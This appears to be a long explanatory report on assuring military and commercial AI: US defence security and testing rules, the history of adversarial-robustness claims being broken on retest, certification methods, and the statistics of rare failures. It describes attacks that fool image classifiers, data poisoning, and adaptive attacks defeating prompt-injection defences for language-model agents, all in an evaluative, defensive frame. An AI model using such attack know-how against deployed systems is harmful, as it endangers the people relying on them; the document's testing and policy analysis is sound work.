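Section 1513 requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it covers any AI system the department acquires, including the source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), development data and the software used to evaluate it. The image software company would therefore have to protect its test programs as well as the model.

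The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and other supply chain risks, adversarial tampering, and theft or accidental exposure. Its requirements must be proportional to the risk, and for the most capable systems they must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

The framework does not bind contractors by itself, so the department must amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require them to follow it. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls the law "an important first". Section 1513 requires the department to build the framework on existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. Outside CMMC assessments are suspended, so contractors may end up assessing their own AI security unless the department creates a separate check.

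The department must also weigh the benefits of security requirements against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in the legal commentary *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed, citing a January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They urge Congress to check that the department takes tampering seriously.

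It is unclear whether the department met the June and August deadlines. The August report goes to congressional committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Congress set a deadline of 16 June for a progress update on Section 1513, but none for the framework or the change to the purchasing rules.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) predates the Act. Since 8 September 2026, teams writing proprietary software for the department may use only formally approved AI services developed to the guide's security requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

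### NIST's voluntary controls

Section 1513 directs the department to draw on NIST's SP 800 series of security documents, which includes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI systems, covering generative AI, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

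NIST also published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A profile describes the results an organisation should aim for, while an overlay specifies controls. Both are voluntary for companies, but the department could make them binding by writing them into its contracts.

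One control in the catalogue, SI-7, requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to its software and information, and to take specified action when they find any. For the image software, the company could calculate a cryptographic hash of the approved model weights w. A hash H(w) is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Each time the software starts, it would calculate the hash of the weights it is about to load, w′, and refuse to run unless

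H(w′) = H(w).

NIST's companion document SP 800-53A describes how to assess the control by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the tools. An assessor could ask which files the company protects, read the log of past alarms, then change one weight in a copy of the model and see whether the software blocks it from loading.

The software could pass this assessment and still be inaccurate, because the hash shows only that the weights have not changed since approval. If someone poisoned the training data before approval, the hash of the poisoned model would still match.

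### Which rules require evidence that AI works

Section 1533 of the 2026 Act requires a department team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds. The team must assess every "major" system, meaning one with at least 500 users a year in the department, unless it is used only for research or testing. An image program that 40 analysts use to choose targets would not count as major, although its mistakes could be far more serious than those of an office chatbot with 5,000 users.

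The table compares these provisions with Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

| Rule | Protection from theft and tampering | Evidence that the system works | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Required across the department | Only for resistance to manipulation | Policy due 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1513 | Required of contractors | Not required | No deadline for the framework |
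| Section 1533 | Part of the assessment | Required for major systems | Framework due 1 June 2027, assessments due 1 January 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Part of the weapon's design | Required for weapons | In force since January 2023 |

A separate provision of the Act, apparently for the intelligence agencies, calls for testing standards that cover performance and safety in common uses such as object recognition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

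Contracts can also cover what a model produces. In October 2026 the department issued standard terms for language models that implement the administration's "unbiased AI" policy, which includes factual accuracy as a principle. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to a notice about a potentially non-compliant output. These terms rely mainly on documents and complaints, so they provide only weak evidence of how often a model is wrong.

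### Testing autonomous weapons against an opponent who adapts

Suppose the company builds its model into a drone that finds and attacks vehicles. The drone is an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Directive 3000.09 requires tests for both kinds of weapon.

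The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that a person guides by hand. The original image software is therefore outside its scope as long as it only shows pictures to analysts, even if commanders use those pictures to plan attacks.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. Verification checks whether a drone meets its specification, such as by returning to base when it loses its radio link. Validation checks whether a drone built to that specification suits the mission. Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults, while in operational tests ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions.

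The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Suppose the drone finds 184 of 200 armoured vehicles (92%) on a test range. An opposing team then learns that the model depends heavily on the outline of the turret, and hides the turrets under nets and hay bales. In a second trial, the drone finds only 98 of 200 (49%), a weakness that testing with uncovered vehicles would not have revealed.

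An opponent might also want the drone to attack the wrong target. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department in a June 2026 letter how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. To test for this, the opposing team could alter a farm lorry to look like a tank. A drone that performs well against hidden tanks may still attack the lorry, so testers need to report the two results separately.

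The directive sets no numerical pass mark. According to a Department of Defense summary, a weapon must have demonstrated "appropriate" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate for each weapon. The directive is clearer about when a weapon must be retested, including when machine learning changes how it operates.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems supervised by an operator do not need this approval, but they must still be tested. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Under Section 1061 of the 2026 Act, the department must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and explain it.

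Outsiders can hardly judge how well any of this works because the department has disclosed little about which weapons went through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be tested for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change.

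### Who runs the tests

The armed services' own test agencies run most operational tests. The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. Its policy, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024), sets out procedures and responsibilities for these tests. For major weapons, US law generally bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test. This makes the tests more independent than the assessments of most high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which providers can carry out themselves.

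In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using support contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly, leaving troops with untested and possibly faulty systems.

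The cut left every testing duty in place, and a smaller office could in principle do the essential work. But Reed's objection is strong for AI, because someone must judge whether an opposing team was skilful enough and whether a retrained model needs a new test. An office with half the staff will have less time for these judgments, just as the department plans to buy many more autonomous systems.

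The department is creating another way to test them. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. Its leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the department buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a realistic test against an adaptive opponent, but troops and civilians would suffer the consequences of any failure it reveals.

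Testing may also lack independence. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Its members will know better than an outside office what troops need, but they will be under pressure to deploy weapons quickly.

### The 2027 defence bill

The House of Representatives passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026, but the full Senate has not taken up its own version. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. If Congress does not enact a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

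According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an attack. The Senate committee's version is much more detailed but does not directly address the existing waivers. Putting the rules into law would make it harder for a defence secretary to weaken them, although Congress might then be slow to update them.

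The Senate version would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give that command its own authority to run operational tests. The Pentagon wants a similar command, but support for it "looks tenuous", according to the Defense Daily headline *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

A House Armed Services subcommittee draft listed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models quickly. Incident reports could show the department how systems fail in use, which neither Section 1512 nor Section 1513 directly measures.

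A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the department's largest AI suppliers to describe their protections against theft and tampering, recertify this information at least every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

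## What happened when robustness claims were tested again

A robustness score depends on both the model and how hard the testers tried to break it. Research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "horse" or "truck", helps to separate the two. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly retested models that others had published as robust, using the same rules. Because only the test changed, a lower second score means the first test was too weak.

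### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. If f is the model, x₁ to xₙ are the test images, y₁ to yₙ their correct labels and ε the largest allowed change, then

robust accuracy = (number of images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ of size at most ε) / n.

Researchers often define the size of a change to an image as the largest change to any single colour value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, a change people rarely notice. Researchers also usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

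Requiring a model to classify an image correctly under every change is a strict condition. In a 2020 table on RobustBench, a website that ranks image classifiers by robustness, an ordinary model classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.00% because testers could make it fail on every image it had got right.

Nobody can check all the allowed changes one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 levels within the limit, so the number of allowed images can have about 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in the *RobustBench* paper that calculating the exact robust accuracy is generally infeasible.

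Testers therefore use attacks, which search for a harmful change. If the search succeeds, the model is not robust on that image. If it fails, a better search might still succeed. Attacks can therefore give only an upper bound:

true robust accuracy ≤ share of images that the model classifies correctly under all the attacks tried.

Suppose a tester makes a model fail on 400 of 1,000 images. Its robust accuracy on the full set is then at most 60%. If a more skilled tester makes it fail on another 250, that upper limit drops to 35%, even though the model hasn't changed. Further attacks on the same images can lower the limit but never raise it.

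### Two rounds of retesting

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defences, or methods for making models robust, that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, using the threat model in each original paper. Seven of them hid the information that common attacks use to guide their search, so those attacks failed even though changes to the input that would fool the model still existed.

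Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partly. Some of the papers had combined their defence with extra training. Without that training, four of the seven defences scored 0% and the others scored 5%, 9% and 55%.

The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. The better-known version scored 47% on CIFAR-10, consistent with its developers' claims.

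Researchers responded with better testing advice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), for example, includes a checklist of common mistakes. More researchers also used adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence with attacks designed against it instead of a fixed set. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), developers tested almost no new defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

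Tramèr and colleagues then retested 13 defences from three leading conferences and brought the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the original claims. Most of the defences added no robustness. The retesters needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. A common mistake among the developers was to reuse an attack designed against an earlier defence. The developers of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

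Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't imply that every published defence fails. But they chose the defences before they knew the results, and each had passed expert review. This is strong evidence that reviewers can't rely on a developer's own adaptive evaluation, even a well-intentioned one.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a defence that only hides information from attackers. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs miss some cases, so their absence does not prove that a defence is sound.

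### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make robustness scores comparable. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that testers can run without adjusting any settings. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their developers had reported, and 13 scored more than 10 percentage points lower. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible one.

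The RobustBench organisers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves instead of relying on developers' own tests. They exclude three kinds of defence because they know of no reliable fixed test for them, including models that make random choices while classifying. AutoAttack also warns users when attacks that use less information about the model clearly outperform those that use more, since this suggests that the better-informed attacks have malfunctioned. If an outside tester gets a lower score for a model with an adaptive evaluation, the website shows that score as well.

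The warning came from the case of one defence, which was also among the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues defeated.

| Test of the same defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The developers' own test | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.5% |
| A simple adaptive evaluation by the RobustBench team | 7.4% |

With an acceptance criterion of 50%, this model would have passed only its developers' test. At 15%, it would also have passed AutoAttack but failed the adaptive evaluation.

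AutoAttack is much more accurate than this for most models that meet the website's restrictions. The leading CIFAR-10 model of 2021 scored 66.58% with AutoAttack and 66.56% when testers added further attacks. But in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble new sets of attacks and applied them to 45 leading defences from RobustBench. They got a lower score than any earlier evaluation for 29 of the 45, without adjusting the attacks to any particular defence.

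### The leading results and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the leader in each of the four tests. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger ones.

| Images | Allowed change | Robust accuracy of the leader | Its accuracy on unaltered images | Best accuracy of any ordinary model |
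|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps per colour value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per colour value | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91% |

Robustness has improved slowly. The leading score in the first of these tests was 65.87% in late 2020 and rose by less than ten points over the following years. The newest model on the website dates from 2024, and higher scores may exist elsewhere. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes an ImageNet model that beat the previous record by 11.4 points.

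All four leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Its developers also ran an adaptive evaluation on a smaller model. This lowered the score more than the ordinary attack did, but much of the method's advantage remained. The result is encouraging, but the developers of nearly all of the 13 defeated defences had also run adaptive evaluations.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. On ImageNet, the most robust model misclassifies about 21% of unaltered images, compared with 9% for the best ordinary model. Some of this gap reflects differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. A provider covered by Article 15 of the EU's AI Act might therefore have to give up some accuracy to gain robustness,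 or the reverse.

A perfect robustness score may be impossible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and predicted that, with more data and computing power, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. In a small study, people also reached only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its label. To meet an acceptance criterion of 95%, a model would therefore have to give some answers that most people would consider wrong.

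A high robust accuracy score applies only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 models when testers count the worst result over several ways of measuring the size of a change. A model that resists many tiny changes across a picture may still fail after a few larger ones.

Robust models also differ from people in how they sort unfamiliar images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' categories. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to generate the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers deliberately looked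 for difficult images, so the gap on everyday photographs could be smaller.

Retesting has also exposed weaknesses outside image recognition. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that 12 recent defences for language models, including some that had looked strong on fixed tests, did much worse against attacks adapted to them.

### Certificates instead of attacks

Certified robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks. Instead of searching for a harmful change, the tester proves that none exists within a certain distance of an input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound, so for the same set of allowed changes

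certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A valid certificate stays valid when better attacks are invented, because they can lower only the accuracy measured under attack. However, certificates often greatly understate how robust a model is, according to Croce and colleagues.

#### Randomised smoothing

One way to certify a large model is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved an exact guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common category. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new noisy copies look much like the old ones, so most of the classifications stay the same.

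Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets a vote for the top category. Suppose that two categories share all the votes, and that an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance r. In the worst case, the top category's share of the votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top category keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for any r smaller than the certified radius

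R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. No change smaller than R can alter the system's answer. A change of 0.5 would leave the top category with at least 91% of the votes.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. If every copy gets the same answer, 688 copies are enough for 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. With 10,000 copies that all agree, the lower bound on p rises to about 0.9993 and the radius to about 1.6. The guarantee covers only the system that takes the vote, so it does not apply if a maker tests that system but sells the underlying model without the voting step to save computing time.

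#### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only changes that are small in Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the certificate's radius of 1.16. In a typical ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by 4 steps out of 255, as the RobustBench test allows, gives a distance of about 6.1. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range gives about 17. A certificate of this size would therefore be no evidence that a vehicle can read altered traffic signs. It also doesn't cover fog, a rotated camera or a new type of scanner, unless the resulting change is very small.

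Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes images harder to recognise, so p tends to fall. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that cover other shapes of change, as well as research on the method's limits.

#### Formal verification

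Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a defined set. One approach tracks the possible range of each value in the network. Suppose a tiny model accepts a part if the score 2a − b is positive, and an attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The score then always lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so no change within these ranges can make the model reject the part. Unlike randomised smoothing, this method doesn't depend on sampling.

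In a large network, these ranges can widen from layer to layer until they are too broad to prove anything, even if the model is robust. Exact methods avoid this problem but, as Croce and colleagues note, do not scale to large enough models. Formal verification is therefore most practical for small networks with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a handful of sensors.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. A regulator or buyer using Part 2 as a product requirement would still have to choose the inputs, the size of the allowed change to each input and the share of inputs that need a proof.

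### Fixed attack lists or adaptive testing?

Anyone who writes a test requirement, such as the adversarial testing clauses in the draft prEN 18282, has to decide whether to name the attacks or let testers design them.

The case for a fixed list of attacks is that two laboratories should get nearly the same result, and makers know in advance what they face. The tests also take little enough effort to repeat after every update, and AutoAttack shows that they can expose badly inflated claims. The RobustBench organisers defend their choice of a fixed list by arguing that adaptive evaluations take a great deal of time and cannot be standardised.

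Even with a fixed list of attacks, small departures from the procedure affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used only a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, enough to turn a narrow failure into a pass. A standard would have to specify the data and the software version as well as the attacks.

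The larger problem is that a fixed list becomes outdated. It contains only attacks known when a committee wrote it, and European standards take years to write and revise. Developers can also tune a product to the list.

Adaptive testing better resembles what a determined attacker would do, and it exposed weaknesses in all 13 defences that the developers' own tests had missed. But the result depends on the tester's skill. If one laboratory reports 50% accuracy under attack and another reports 20%, the lower figure is the better estimate, but the maker has a reason to hire the first laboratory next time. A certificate of conformity would not show whether a product passed because it is robust or because its tester was inexperienced.

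An adaptive tester can work with only the information an outsider would have and still change tactics after each failure. The studies of image classifiers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model, and attacks designed without that knowledge mostly failed against commercial cars. Makers may therefore object that adaptive tests exaggerate the danger. That is a good reason to choose a realistic threat model, but it does not justify a fixed list of attacks.

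Several proposals combine a common test with adaptive evaluations. RobustBench, for example, gives every model the same test, adds adaptive evaluations where a warning appears, and records the lowest score from any source. A standard could do the same, but developers would need a reason to invite outside testers, because further tests can only lower their recorded score.

*Auto-ART* proposes to automate more of the work by combining tests under several threat models with a check for defences that merely hide information. The check detected 11 of 12 known cases, which is promising, but 12 cases are too few to show how often it would miss new kinds of these defences.

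Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. AI could change this. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can break published image defences without human help, which is difficult even for experts. If the models become reliable at it, a laboratory could test every product with adaptive attacks at a modest cost, though attackers could use the same tools.

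For software agents that use language models, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for a standardised, independent testing protocol that takes each defence into account and covers many kinds of attack. No such protocol exists yet.

The most practical standard would probably specify the effort required for an adaptive test rather than the attacks used in it. Testers would first run a dated list of attacks against every product, and a committee could revise the list each year without reopening the whole standard. Independent testers with stated qualifications would then attack the high-risk products that passed, working under a stated threat model for a minimum number of hours. The acceptance criterion would apply to the lower of the two scores. Suppose the criterion is 60%, and a product scores 70% on the list but 52% after 100 hours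 of adaptive testing. The product would fail, and its maker would learn that the list had overstated the product's robustness by at least 18 points.

Two teams could still get different scores after the same number of hours, so this design would make the procedure repeatable but not the result. A regulator could measure the variation by occasionally giving the same product to two teams. It could also accept a valid certificate instead of attacks for the changes the certificate covers, leaving testers more time for everything else.

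## How much a passed test can show about rare failures and real use

A system that passes a test without failures may still fail in use. The result sets an upper limit on the system's plausible failure rate. That limit depends mainly on the number of trials, but also on assumptions about those trials that often don't hold for AI systems.

Suppose a company sells online shops an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to handle refund requests. The agent fails when it pays the wrong amount.

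### The limit from a clean test

Let p be the unknown chance that the agent fails on a request. If requests are independent, the chance of n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent handles 1,000 test requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 0.3%, fewer than one in 20 such 1,000-request tests would finish without a failure. At a 0.3% failure rate, a shop with 100,000 requests a month could still see 300 wrong payments a month.

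Every failure in the test raises the bound.

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.7% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing AI controllers, uses a simulated robot to show how many runs a test can require. About 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the robot fails less than 5% of the time, but the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. The tester can save effort by adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. However, a company that checks the ordinary confidence bound after every run and stops at the first good result will pass too often. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks them, but they require somewhat more runs.

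A test that finds no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far such a result should change a buyer's mind. If a buyer thinks it equally likely that a model produces harmful output once in 100 prompts or once in 200, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench, lowers the chance of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 44%. Kaur found eight sets of safety tests adequate by this standard for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

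### Passing by luck

Chance also affects results near a pass mark, such as China's minimum of 90% acceptable answers. If a chatbot gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 88% to 92%.

If a test requires 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, a chatbot whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% has about a 17% chance of passing. If its maker can try five times with fresh questions and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 60%. A chatbot with a true rate of 91% has about a 12% chance of failing. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% would have to require about 916 acceptable answers, and would then reject many chatbots that meet that standard.

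Comparisons between products have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing language model tests, warns that a two-point difference in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often too small to distinguish from chance. For example, if two models each answer a separate set of 2,000 questions and score around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points.

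### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate a low rate of fatal crashes. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then n miles without a failure give confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table also applies this calculation to more common events.

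| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths, and real cars will have crashes. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

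Cars accumulate miles faster after release. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
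|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of between 0.6 and 8.8 over that distance, so chance cannot explain the difference. Waymo states that its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Even if nobody had died in those 271.3 million miles, the result would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the death rate was below the 2013 national rate.

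The comparison has weaknesses that more mileage won't fix. Waymo analyses its own record, although other researchers can repeat the work from public crash reports. Its benchmark covers surface streets in cities with little snow and does not adjust for the time of day. Many crashes by human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate for injury crashes. It does not do this for serious crashes, so human drivers probably look slightly safer than they are.

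### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft computers have to meet much stricter targets. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), the aviation guideline ARP 4754 sets an acceptable failure probability for each aircraft function. For critical functions such as flight control, that probability is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one computer.

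Butler and Finelli's NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in a journal in 1993, argues that no kind of testing can feasibly establish the very low failure rates that such software requires. Its example is a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

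They also examined three ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Speeding up tests helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly, and flight controls process about ten inputs a second. Even for a system that receives one input a minute, tests at 1,000 times normal speed would take 42 years to find the last bug.

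The remaining approach is to have several separately written programs vote on each output. Multiplying their failure rates gives a very low combined rate, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates. The same objection applies to a system that combines several AI models, especially if they were trained on similar data.

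Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the levels of software reliability anyone can scientifically justify are relatively modest.

Aviation standards govern how engineers develop software as well as how they test it. Levy and Perl describe one such standard, DO-178, which requires developers to trace their work through the software's whole life and demonstrate that the software performs its intended function. They report that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This record is strong evidence that the overall approach works, but it does not measure how much the standard contributes, because aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots. Careful development also cannot correct a requirement that was wrong from the start.

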